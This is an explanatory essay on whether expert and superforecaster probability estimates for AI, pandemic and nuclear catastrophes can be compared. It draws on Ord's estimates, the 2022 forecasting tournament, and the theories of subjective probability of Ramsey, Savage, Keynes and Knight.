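# Can subjective probabilities for AI, pandemic and nuclear catastrophe be meaningfully compared?

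## What the numbers are and where they come from

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that represents how strongly a person expects an event, given what they know. For disasters without precedent, it is often the only kind of number available. Researchers have collected such numbers for global catastrophes since at least 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran an informal survey. Artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics and nuclear war are recurring subjects of these estimates.

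The estimates tend to appear in a single table with a row for each danger. Governments, funders and journalists read the table as a ranking, but it isn't obvious that they should. Nuclear weapons have existed for almost 80 years, so there is some history to study, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Different people supplied the numbers for different dangers, and they did not always answer the same question. Some readers think the numbers share one scale anyway, others think the comparison is meaningless, and others accept only some comparisons. Much of the argument is about two tables, one by a single author and one from a tournament with 169 participants.

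### Ord's table

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's future, in 2020. In it he gave his personal estimates of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Four of them matter here:

- unaligned AI: about 1 in 10
- engineered pandemics: about 1 in 30
- nuclear war: about 1 in 1,000
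- natural pandemics: about 1 in 10,000

He put the total from all sources at 1 in 6.

Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction would count, but so would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia, even if billions of people stayed alive. "Unaligned AI" means, roughly, AI that pursues goals its makers would not endorse, but the boundaries are vague. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, lists five kinds of AI disaster, including misuse by a power-hungry operator and AI that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect. Ord does not make clear which of the five his 1 in 10 estimate covers.

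Ord asked readers not to take the numbers as objective or precise. He wanted them to show the right order of magnitude, and he wrote that each could easily be 3 times higher or lower. The top two rows would swap if the AI estimate fell to 1 in 30 and the engineered pandemic estimate rose to 1 in 10. AI stays ahead of nuclear war anywhere within these margins, but its probability could be anywhere from 11 to 900 times as high.

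A factor of 3 may also be too narrow. The same commentary suggests that a person could reasonably remain uncertain by orders of magnitude about existential risks, even after years of work. This seems right at least for AI and engineered pandemics, where there is little past experience to correct a bad guess.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the summer of 2021, the economist Ezra Karger and the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock applied for a grant to run a large tournament on existential risks. Karger gave their reasons in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Many people cited Ord's table, but it held the forecasts of one person, who could hardly be a specialist in every field it covered. After COVID-19 struck, many people also claimed to have seen such a thing coming, but Karger and Tetlock could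 find no systematic record of what a large group had expected beforehand. Rodriguez had run into a similar problem when she tried to collect estimates of the chance of nuclear war. She found only a handful, and they concerned different kinds of nuclear exchange.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 under the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Karger and Tetlock lead with Josh Rosenberg. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as who will win a foreign election. The experts worked on AI, nuclear policy, biological risk or existential risk in general. (Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the split as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That looks like a slip,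 since the accompanying table counts 88 superforecasters on the AI questions alone.)

Forecasting went in four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields, and people revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone could revise again.
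4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and updated if it found anything new there.

At every stage, people explained their forecasts in writing, producing more than five million words. Everyone had to forecast the main catastrophe and extinction questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as spending on AI training. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so on the long-run questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring.

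The organisers spent about six months on definitions, which may be the most useful thing they did for comparing dangers. Karger had found that people who wrote about "AI risk" could mean anything from an annoyance to human extinction. In the XPT, an event counts as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Extinction means that fewer than 5,000 humans are left. The wording is nearly the same for each danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* quotes the nuclear version in full. It refers to "incidents involving nuclear weapons" rather than "nuclear war", so a nuclear attack by terrorists would count too.

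The table below gives each group's median answer for 2100, meaning that half the group gave a higher number and half a lower one. The medians for the superforecasters and the AI experts come from Hadshar, those for the experts on biological risk come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and those for the nuclear experts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's post.

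| Danger, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts | Domain experts who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% | 30 (29 on extinction) |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% | 13 |
| Pathogens (engineered plus natural) | 1.8% | 3.85% | 0.012% | 1.01% | 7 |

The superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons as the most likely cause of a catastrophe and AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The ranking therefore depends on how many deaths the question asks about and, for extinction, also on the date. In every row, the experts on a danger gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters did.

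In the two expert columns, thirty AI specialists produced the top row, thirteen nuclear specialists the middle row and seven biorisk specialists the bottom one, so the columns don't show one group's ranking. These specialists also forecast the other dangers, but the columns leave those answers out. This matters because Williams writes that every type of expert in the tournament, domain experts included, thought biological risk the least likely of the three to cause extinction. The medians in the table don't fit that description, because the biorisk experts' 1.01% is nearly twice the nuclear experts' 0.55%. Both groups are too small to put much weight on which median is larger.

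### The odd row out

The organisers collected the pathogen figures differently from the rest. The tournament's funders worried about information hazards, since a written debate on how a pathogen might kill billions could give ideas to somebody who wanted to try it. The organisers therefore kept the questions on catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament and put them in two short surveys, one before it and one after, with no written reasons required. The published figures are from the later survey, which 73 superforecasters and 7 biorisk experts completed. The teams did debate a milder question, whether a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, but nobody had to defend a number for 10% or for extinction.

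According to Williams, the superforecasters' median for extinction from an engineered pathogen fell by an order of magnitude between the two surveys, as did both groups' medians for extinction from a natural one. The biorisk experts' figure for engineered pathogens rose slightly, but only half of them answered the second time, so the rise could reflect who responded rather than any change of opinion. The superforecasters' tenfold drop is larger than the gap between their extinction figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which is about sixfold. If the institute had published the earlier survey instead, pathogens might well have ranked level with or above nuclear weapons.

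Each pathogen entry is also a sum. The survey asked about engineered and natural pathogens separately. For catastrophe the superforecasters' medians were 0.8% and 1%, and for extinction 0.01% and 0.0018%; the biorisk experts' were 3% and 0.85%, then 1% and 0.01%. Adding two medians does not in general give the median of the totals. Take three imaginary forecasters:

| | Engineered | Natural | Total |
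| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2% | 3% | 3.2% |
| B | 1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| C | 4% | 1% | 5% |

The median for each kind of pathogen is 1%, so the two medians add up to 2%, but the median of the three totals is 3.2%. (Addition also counts a future with both disasters twice, which makes little difference when the numbers are this small.) The nuclear and AI rows don't have this problem because people gave one number for each. We can't tell from the published medians whether the true pathogen median would be higher or lower than 1.8%.

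Something similar happens with the overall risk, which the tournament asked about in a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. Yet the superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes such as asteroids add up to less than half of their 1%. Some of the gap may come from dangers that had no question of their own, and some probably arises because the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total.

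### When people gave these answers

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction dates from before most of the public had used a chatbot of that kind. Nuclear war, by contrast, was already a prominent concern. Russia had invaded Ukraine that February, and the scenario that came up most often in the teams' notes was a Russian nuclear strike after a defeat there. Some forecasters argued that the world was in an unusually dangerous period, while others accused them of giving too much weight to the latest news.

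The two tables are also not fully independent. The question sheets listed Ord's estimates among the earlier forecasts, so the participants could see his numbers when they chose their own.

The months of debate may have added little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters changed the other group's views much, although the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

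### What kind of number this is

Older accounts of probability start from frequencies. If you roll a fair die many times, about one roll in six shows a three, and the probability is that long-run share. Asteroid impact is the one danger in *The Precipice* that allows something close to this. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* recounts that in 2022 Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate that an asteroid large enough to cause extinction has about a 1 in 300 million chance of hitting the Earth in the next century. Ord's figure for asteroids was 1 in a million. The two may not cover quite the same outcomes, but they differ by a factor of 300, even though asteroids have the best physical record of any danger in the book.

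There is no series of past AI catastrophes, or of nuclear wars that killed 800 million people, from which to calculate a frequency. The 4% for nuclear catastrophe is how likely the forecasters think it is, given their evidence. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake, and those probabilities should change when the evidence does.

It can still be checked to some extent. A weather forecaster can't rerun tomorrow either, but if she gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain on several hundred days, we can count how many of those days were wet. If about a sixth were, she is well calibrated, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Calibration applies only to a set of forecasts. If no nuclear catastrophe occurs by 2100, neither the person who said 4% nor the person who said 8% was wrong.

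There is therefore almost nothing to calibrate forecasts of human extinction against. Three months before the XPT opened, its organisers wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that forecasting tournaments are a poor match for existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. The shorter-run questions give some feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, none of which involved a catastrophe.

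Very small probabilities raise a further problem. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most research on good forecasting uses questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. He said that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very low probabilities, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. Someone who is excellent at telling 60% from 70% may have no particular skill at telling 0.01% from 0.1%, and the whole extinction half of the table depends on the second skill.

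### Levels, ratios and ranks

People who quote these tables want different things from them. A government considering whether to create a new agency for AI wants to know the level, meaning how likely a catastrophe is. A foundation with a fixed budget may care more about ratios, meaning how many times more likely one danger is than another. Many readers just want the rank, meaning which of the three is most likely.

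*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance* suggests treating Ord's figures as ranks, because a subjective probability is a kind of ranking system. But Ord's figures claim more than an order. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war is claiming that the AI catastrophe is a hundred times as likely, and ought to pay a hundred times as much for a ticket that wins the same prize if it happens. Still, the article has a point, because the ranking can be right even when the numbers are badly off.

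How badly depends on the kind of error. Suppose everyone overstates every small probability tenfold. All the levels are wrong, but the ratios and ranks come through untouched, since the factor cancels:

10*p* / 10*q* = *p* / *q*

Suppose people inflate tiny probabilities more than moderate ones, for example by reporting the square root of the number they ought to give. Extinction chances of 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons would become 6.2% and 2.7%. The ratio would shrink from about 5 to about 2.3, but the AI figure would still be higher, as it would under any distortion that preserves the order of the numbers.

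The ranking can be wrong if the size of the error differs between dangers. For example, if the superforecasters' AI figure is ten times too high and their nuclear figure is correct, the AI figure should be 0.038%, which is lower than the nuclear one. Much of the dispute over these comparisons is about whether such uneven errors are likely and how large they could be.

Ord's table and the superforecasters' extinction column show that the three kinds of comparison can give different results. Their estimates of nuclear risk are close, at 0.1% and 0.074%, but Ord's estimate is 26 times theirs for AI and more than 300 times theirs for engineered pathogens. Ord's term covers more than extinction and his century ends in 2120, which must explain part of the gap. The broader term is a natural explanation for AI, where a permanent loss of control without extinction is a standard worry. It is harder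 to see why it should matter so much more for pathogens than for nuclear war.

Ord and the superforecasters also disagree on some of the ratios between risks. Hadshar writes that both make AI roughly ten times likelier than nuclear weapons to end humanity, and nuclear weapons roughly ten times likelier than natural causes. The table in the same post supports the second ratio, but for the first it gives about 5 to 1 for the superforecasters and 100 to 1 for Ord. A reader who commented on the institute's announcement calculated the most striking difference. The superforecasters make extinction from nuclear weapons 7.4 times likelier than extinction from an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord makes nuclear war about 30 times *less* likely than an engineered pandemic to destroy humanity's prospects. They rank these two risks in opposite order, though both rank AI first.

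The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters also depends on whether one subtracts or divides. In its announcement, the institute said that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, and specified that it was measuring in percentage points. For extinction, the AI medians of 3% and 0.38% are 2.6 points apart, while the nuclear medians are only half a point apart. The ratios are nearly the same, with the experts' median about 8 times the superforecasters' for AI and about 7 times for nuclear weapons. The largest ratio is for engineered pathogens, where the biorisk experts' 1% is a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

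The participants' funding priorities did not simply follow their estimates of catastrophe risk. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one from AI. The superforecasters put nuclear risk first only in the later survey, and only when asked how they would divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. Hadshar guesses that they saw work on AI risk as underfunded at the margin. They may also have been thinking of the extinction estimates, in which AI ranked highest.

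## The view that the three risks can be compared on one scale

Anyone who divides $10,000 between AI risk and nuclear risk acts on some view of how likely each disaster is, even if they never write down a number. The case for a single scale starts from choices like this. In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the bets they would take. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same idea, and the American statistician Leonard Savage built it into a full theory of decision in the 1950s.

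If you would buy a ticket that pays $100 in the event of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at any price below $4, and sell it at any price above, your degree of belief in that catastrophe is 4%. This assumes for now that the winner could cash the ticket. You could price a ticket on AI or on a pandemic in the same way, whether your price comes from a long historical record or from an argument about machines that nobody has built yet. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can quantify, from uncertainty, which they can't. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that this distinction disappears on the betting approach, because a person's betting odds supply a number for either.

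### Prices that guarantee a loss

People could name any prices they like, so the argument also needs a reason why the prices should follow the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. They will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. They spend $1.02 and are certain to get exactly $1 back. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book.

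The same argument applies to catastrophes. Suppose somebody will buy or sell tickets that pay $100 if a pandemic happens, at $2 for an engineered pandemic, $1 for a natural one, and $5 for either, and suppose that at most one can happen. A bettor could sell them the $5 ticket and buy the other two from them for $3. If a pandemic comes, they collect $100 and owe $100. If none comes, nobody owes anything. Either way they lose $2, and they can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the combined ticket at the sum of the other two.

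In general, prices that break the rules of probability allow a Dutch book. Lehman and Kemeny proved the converse in 1955, which is roughly that prices that obey the rules do not allow one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses some obvious replies. You can refuse to bet. You may never meet a bookmaker who would exploit you, and one who took the opposite side of every bet would give you a guaranteed profit. So the threat of losing money can't be the real reason to obey the rules. A better reading, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, treats the loss as a symptom of inconsistency. The person in the pandemic example is inconsistent because they have priced the same thing at both $3 and $5.

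Consistency doesn't make anyone's numbers right. A person can consistently accept Ord's 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, or swap the two. Defenders of the view accept this. Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, writes that it is a mistake to speak of *the* probability of something when there is only yours or mine. He also limits his account of decisions to a single decision maker, or a group acting as one. The betting argument therefore supports comparing one superforecaster's numbers for AI and nuclear weapons in the XPT table, but it doesn't directly support comparing the AI experts' 12% with the nuclear experts' 8%.

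Accepting the rules makes it possible to combine uncertainties. Lindley mentions a politician who preferred adverbs to numbers, and remarks that adverbs are hard to combine. Hadshar quotes a calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that combines four probabilities. Carlsmith gave 65% to advanced AI systems of a certain kind becoming feasible by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to deploy them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build, and 65% to some of them then seeking power in ways that do enormous damage. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the probability of all four is their product, about 14%.

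### Eggs and urns

A ranking doesn't require numbers. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, imagines offering a man a dollar if he chooses between a brown egg and a white egg and the one he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. Savage postulates that the size of the prize shouldn't matter, so someone who bets on the brown egg for a dollar should also bet on it for a penny.

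Lindley measures your probability for an event by comparing the event with a draw from an urn. The urn holds *N* balls, as alike as possible except that *R* are red. Someone draws one at random, which means you would be equally happy with a prize for ball 57 or for ball 12. You then choose between two offers of the same prize, one if the ball is red and one if the event happens. Lindley varies the number of red balls until you no longer care which offer you get. Your probability for the event is then *R*/*N*.

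To compare two catastrophes, we do this once for each and compare the urns. If each urn holds a million balls, a person who shares the superforecasters' median views on extinction should settle on 3,800 red balls for AI and 740 for nuclear weapons. The balls are identical in both urns, so calling extinction from AI "about five times as likely" has a definite meaning, however different the two dangers are.

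Like the urn, the wheel that decision analysts often use represents a probability physically, with a coloured sector that can be made wider or narrower. But *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment in which people estimated uncertain quantities slightly more accurately when they were given a value and asked for its probability than when they were shown a probability on a wheel and asked for the value. The wheel would hardly work for extinction, because a probability of 0.074% corresponds to a sector about a quarter of a degree wide.

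### Nobody can collect on extinction

In Savage's story, we replace the man's two eggs with good ones whatever he guesses. He has no reason to care about the eggs themselves, so his choice depends only on which one he thinks is good. Nobody could make the same offer for a catastrophe, because a ruined world can't be replaced.

Lindley sees the problem. His example is a prize of £10,000 if a nuclear weapon explodes within 50 miles of you next year. You would value the money differently while fleeing from the radiation. If *p* is your real probability and the prize would be worth only a fraction *k* of its normal value after the catastrophe, you will be indifferent when the share of red balls is roughly

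*r* = *kp*

which is too low. The error also need not be the same for each danger. Take the superforecasters' 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 2.13% for an AI one, and suppose that money would keep a quarter of its value after the first and half after the second. Both urns would come out at about 1% red, with AI slightly ahead, so the ranking would flip although nobody had changed their mind about anything. For extinction *k* is zero. Every urn would have no red balls, and all the dangers would tie.

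Ramsey's method relied on "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth makes no difference in itself to how well things go for the person. The proposition that there will be a nuclear war is clearly not one of them. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a version of Ramsey's theorem that doesn't need such propositions, but a theorem of this sort doesn't supply a prize that an interviewer could offer.

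One reply is to drop the prize and ask people to imagine the comparison and say which is more likely, a red ball or the catastrophe. Lindley assumes that people can separate how uncertain they are about the explosion from how much they would hate it. He adds that a measurement can make sense before anyone knows how to carry it out, as measuring the distance to the Moon did. The reply seems reasonable, but it weakens the view somewhat, because for extinction it leaves little more than a kind of question that Savage objected to. He was happy to ask people what they would do in an imaginary situation, but not simply which event they thought more probable, since the answer might have no connection with how they behave.

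Another reply is that the bet can be paid in advance. *Betting on bad futures* describes a suggestion from the economist Garett Jones that the optimist pay the pessimist today, and the pessimist pay the money back with extra if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Caplan paid $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second such bet, with Greg Colbourn.

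The return Yudkowsky could earn on the money affects how much such a bet reveals about his estimate of the chance of doom. Ignoring interest, he comes out ahead on average if he thinks the chance is above 50%. But $100 invested at 3% a year above inflation grows to about $147 in 13 years, which lowers the break-even point to about 27%. At 5.5% it grows to $200, so the break-even point is zero and the bet is an ordinary loan. A pessimist may also have to guarantee repayment. In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, one commenter argued that a pessimist who wants to fund PauseAI, a campaign group, would do better to donate directly than to lock up twice the sum as a guarantee.

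Prepaid bets have a worse problem when they are used to compare dangers. The pessimist could take two such bets, one that she repays unless AI has caused extinction and one that she repays unless nuclear war has. She would repay both if anyone survived and neither if no one did. The two bets are therefore worth the same to her whichever danger she fears more, so prepaid bets could at best reveal her total probability of extinction. They can separate the dangers only for catastrophes that leave survivors, and then the changing value of money is a problem again.

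The remaining option is to bet on proxy events, such as a single nuclear detonation in the next decade. People can settle those bets and collect their winnings. If a catastrophe could only happen through the proxy event, its probability is the probability of the proxy times the probability of catastrophe given the proxy. Bets can measure the first probability but not the second, and most of the disagreement about extinction is likely to be about the second. Karger and colleagues also describe proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive".

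### People who can't choose

All of this assumes that people can compare the catastrophe ticket with any urn. Savage's first postulate requires that, for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. But someone thinking about AI extinction may not be able to say which is true of them. They might prefer the catastrophe ticket to an urn with 10 red balls in a million, and prefer an urn with 200,000 red balls to the ticket, but have no idea how to answer for 2,000 or 20,000.

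Savage gives a way to tell whether a person who can't choose between two options is indifferent or stuck. If they are indifferent, a tiny bonus on one side will settle the choice. A person who can't choose at 2,000 red balls, and still can't at 20,000, is stuck, because even a tenfold increase didn't settle it.

Savage considered a theory that would allow for incomparable options. He guessed that it would lose a lot of power for little extra realism, though he admitted that only a serious attempt could show this. Some statisticians replace the single probability with a lower and an upper one. Lindley, who is firmer than Savage, says he has never met a problem that this approach solved and ordinary probability couldn't.

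Both men also regard the theory as a standard to aim at, not a description of how people think. Ramsey moved towards this view in a note from 1929. *Probability and Partial Belief* gives up the psychological reading of his essay and treats probability as a condition of consistency. On this view, gaps in real people's preferences don't refute the theory, just as bad arithmetic doesn't refute arithmetic. But the defence is weaker than it looks. If there is no fact about whether a person's urn holds 2,000 red balls or 20,000, consistency only requires them to pick some number and stick to it. A survey will then record that number, and readers can't tell that 50 others would have done as well. Savage also applied the theory to artificially small and simple decision problems, and said that he could give no general criteria for choosing them. The fate of humanity up to 2100 is not obviously a problem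 of that kind.

### Budgets compare the risks anyway

Many people who use these tables would not be much troubled by this, because they compare the risks for a practical reason. A foundation with $10 million has to divide it somehow. If it gives $8 million to work on AI and $2 million to nuclear policy, it has compared the two dangers, whether or not it believes they can be compared. If it refuses to state numbers, it still makes the comparison but hides it.

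A result in Lindley strengthens this point. A consistent person chooses by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good or bad it would be. An observer who sees only the choices can work out these products, but not the probabilities and values separately. So critics can't tell from the foundation's budget whether it thinks an AI disaster is likely or only that one would be terrible. If the foundation publishes its probabilities, critics can dispute them, and readers can use them without sharing its values.

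The practical case also doesn't need much precision. Ord asks only for the right order of magnitude, so someone comparing a risk with the chance of drawing a red ball could use just a few urns, with 1 red ball in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. Someone who can't decide between 1 in 400 and 1 in 600 may still have no trouble choosing among these urns.

Still, having to choose doesn't make people's assumptions sound. The practical argument is a good reason for them to state those assumptions, but dividing the foundation's money according to a number that somebody made up is little better than tossing a coin.

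### Why the likelier danger may get less money

The XPT's participants treated probability and priority as separate questions. Hadshar reports twelve sets of their answers on how to divide money or researchers, and AI received the largest share in eleven of them, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI one.

There is nothing inconsistent about this. What an extra dollar achieves depends roughly on

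probability × harm × share of the risk that the dollar removes

Suppose, for illustration, that a grant would remove a thousandth of the nuclear risk or three thousandths of the AI risk, because fewer people already work on AI. Using the superforecasters' figures, the grant would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.004 percentage points if spent on nuclear work and by about 0.0064 if spent on AI, even though they consider an AI catastrophe less likely. But as Hadshar notes, if nothing can be done about AI risk, its size makes no difference to where the money should go.

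Differences in harm could explain the same answers without any difference in funding. A "catastrophe" can kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction medians by their catastrophe medians suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 2% of nuclear ones. This is a rough estimate, because a ratio of two medians may not match what any one forecaster believes. Someone who cares mainly about extinction would put AI first on those numbers alone.

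We can't tell from the allocation results which explanation is right. Hadshar's guess that AI work is underfunded fits the one exception, the superforecasters' later division of $50 billion, in which they put nuclear risk first. But the wording also changed, from "X-risk avoidance" in the $10,000 question, which suggests extinction, to "catastrophic risk avoidance" in the $50 billion question, and the superforecasters' own forecasts of catastrophe were highest for nuclear weapons. Neither explanation fits all the results, since superforecasters had put AI first when they answered the same question before the tournament.

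## The view that the numbers cannot be compared

For Savage, a person who can't choose between two urns falls short of a standard. The economist John Maynard Keynes had suggested earlier, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), that there may be no right answer for such a person to find. He held that for some pairs of probabilities, neither is greater than the other and the two are not equal.

Keynes thought of a probability as the degree of belief that a body of evidence justifies. He imagined three sets of experiments, each supporting a different general law. The first set is the largest, the second varies the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third supports a broader law. Keynes thought there was no answer to which law is most probable, because nothing determines how many extra experiments would make up for less care. He also thought that if the barometer is high but the clouds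 are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely, so someone going for a walk may as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

Keynes pictured probabilities as points on paths that run from impossibility to certainty. Two points on the same path can be ranked by which is nearer to certainty, but two points on separate paths may have no order. Similarly, a book in red morocco leather resembles both one in blue morocco and one in red calfskin, but neither resemblance has to be closer than the other.

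The paths can cross, however, and the ordinary numbers from 0 to 1 lie along one of them, so a probability without a number can still be higher or lower than one with a number. Someone could accept all this and hold that the probability of AI ending humanity is above 1 in 300 million, Salotti's figure for asteroids, while denying that it has any particular value. Keynes therefore left room for some comparisons, but put the burden of justifying them on whoever makes them.

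In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of almost the same name, Keynes (1937) described roulette, life expectancy and even the weather as at most moderately uncertain. He contrasted them with matters about which "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever", including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. Because his examples include a war and a new technology, his doubt applies to probabilities of nuclear catastrophe as well as AI catastrophe.

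### Risk and uncertainty

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. Some can be calculated, such as the chance of rolling a six, which follows from the shape of the die. Others come from counting cases, as when an insurer uses fires in similar buildings to find the chance that a building will burn down. The rest are estimates. Knight's example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory. He calculates what he can, but there are too few similar decisions to count, so he forms a judgement and then judges how far to trust it.

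Knight called estimates like the manufacturer's "uncertainty" and other probabilities "risk". The difference matters to a business because it can pool risks. If an insurer knows roughly how many houses in a thousand will burn, the losses become a regular cost like rent. The manufacturer cannot spread his mistake this way because he does not have a thousand factories.

Extinction from AI and extinction from nuclear war both look like uncertainty on this account. But Knight made two concessions that weaken the distinction here. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so fire insurance and the manufacturer's hunch differ only in degree. He also granted that when only a single case is at issue, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He thought sensible people rarely see a case as wholly isolated unless their whole fortune or life is at stake. The second concession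 therefore applies to extinction, which puts everyone's life at stake and which nobody can pool.

### Testing the premises

Keynes and Knight together supply an argument against ranking the three dangers:

- The probability of a catastrophe is the degree of belief that the evidence justifies.
- Degrees of belief that rest on quite different kinds of evidence may have no order.
- The evidence on AI, pandemics and nuclear war differs in this way.
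- If the evidence fixes no order, a forecaster who states one has supplied it personally.

A ranking would then describe the forecasters and not the dangers.

In his 1926 essay, Ramsey rejected Keynes's starting point. He wrote that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and he suspected that other people couldn't either. On his view, anyone who can price both a bet on AI catastrophe and a bet on nuclear catastrophe has compared the two, whatever evidence they have.

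The argument from consistency answers the objection that a single person can't hold comparable beliefs about AI and nuclear war. But consistency alone can't show which danger the evidence makes more likely, which is what readers of a risk table want to know.

Keynes had already argued that prices do not reveal probabilities. In August 1912, underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure against Woodrow Wilson winning the American presidency for 60% of the sum insured, against William Taft for 30% and against Theodore Roosevelt for 20%. A broker who sold £100 of cover against each candidate would collect £110 and pay out £100. The rates also rose with demand, even though demand did not make a candidate more likely to win. A premium only has to exceed the probability, so it gives only an upper limit on that probability.

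As a follower of Ramsey can point out, the underwriters never named a price at which they would both buy and sell. But some people have no such price, like the person who cannot decide at either 2,000 or 20,000 red balls. For them, Ramsey's method assumes what Keynes doubted, that their probabilities can be put in order.

Betting has no bearing on the factual question of whether the evidence about the three dangers differs in kind. Knight's remark that nothing is unique suggests that "in kind" is too strong. The last premise also goes too far. Keynes described how the rates for reinsuring the *Waratah*, a ship that vanished in South African waters, moved from 75% to 83% to 78% as news came in. He thought the figures were arbitrary, but only within wide limits. An underwriter's whim might explain the difference between 75% and 83%, but would hardly explain one between 75% and 1%.

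### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

The best-known recent version of the view is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their argument doesn't depend on Keynes's logic. They find only three ways a forecaster could convince somebody who doesn't already agree.

A forecaster can support a probability with past cases, as a car insurer does. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

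A well-tested theory would also be enough to support a probability estimate. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power a human-level system would need, based on the assumption that it must match the human brain. Even if that assumption were right, the estimates would not cover the risk of losing control of the system.

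The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) wrote down, and found speculation that anyone might offer. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

A good track record would not show that a forecaster's very low probabilities can be compared. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. On the XPT's extinction questions, where the superforecasters' medians for all three dangers are below 1%, the cautious forecaster would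 have given 1% every time. The three dangers would then be tied, and nobody could tell from past scores that the numbers were wrong.

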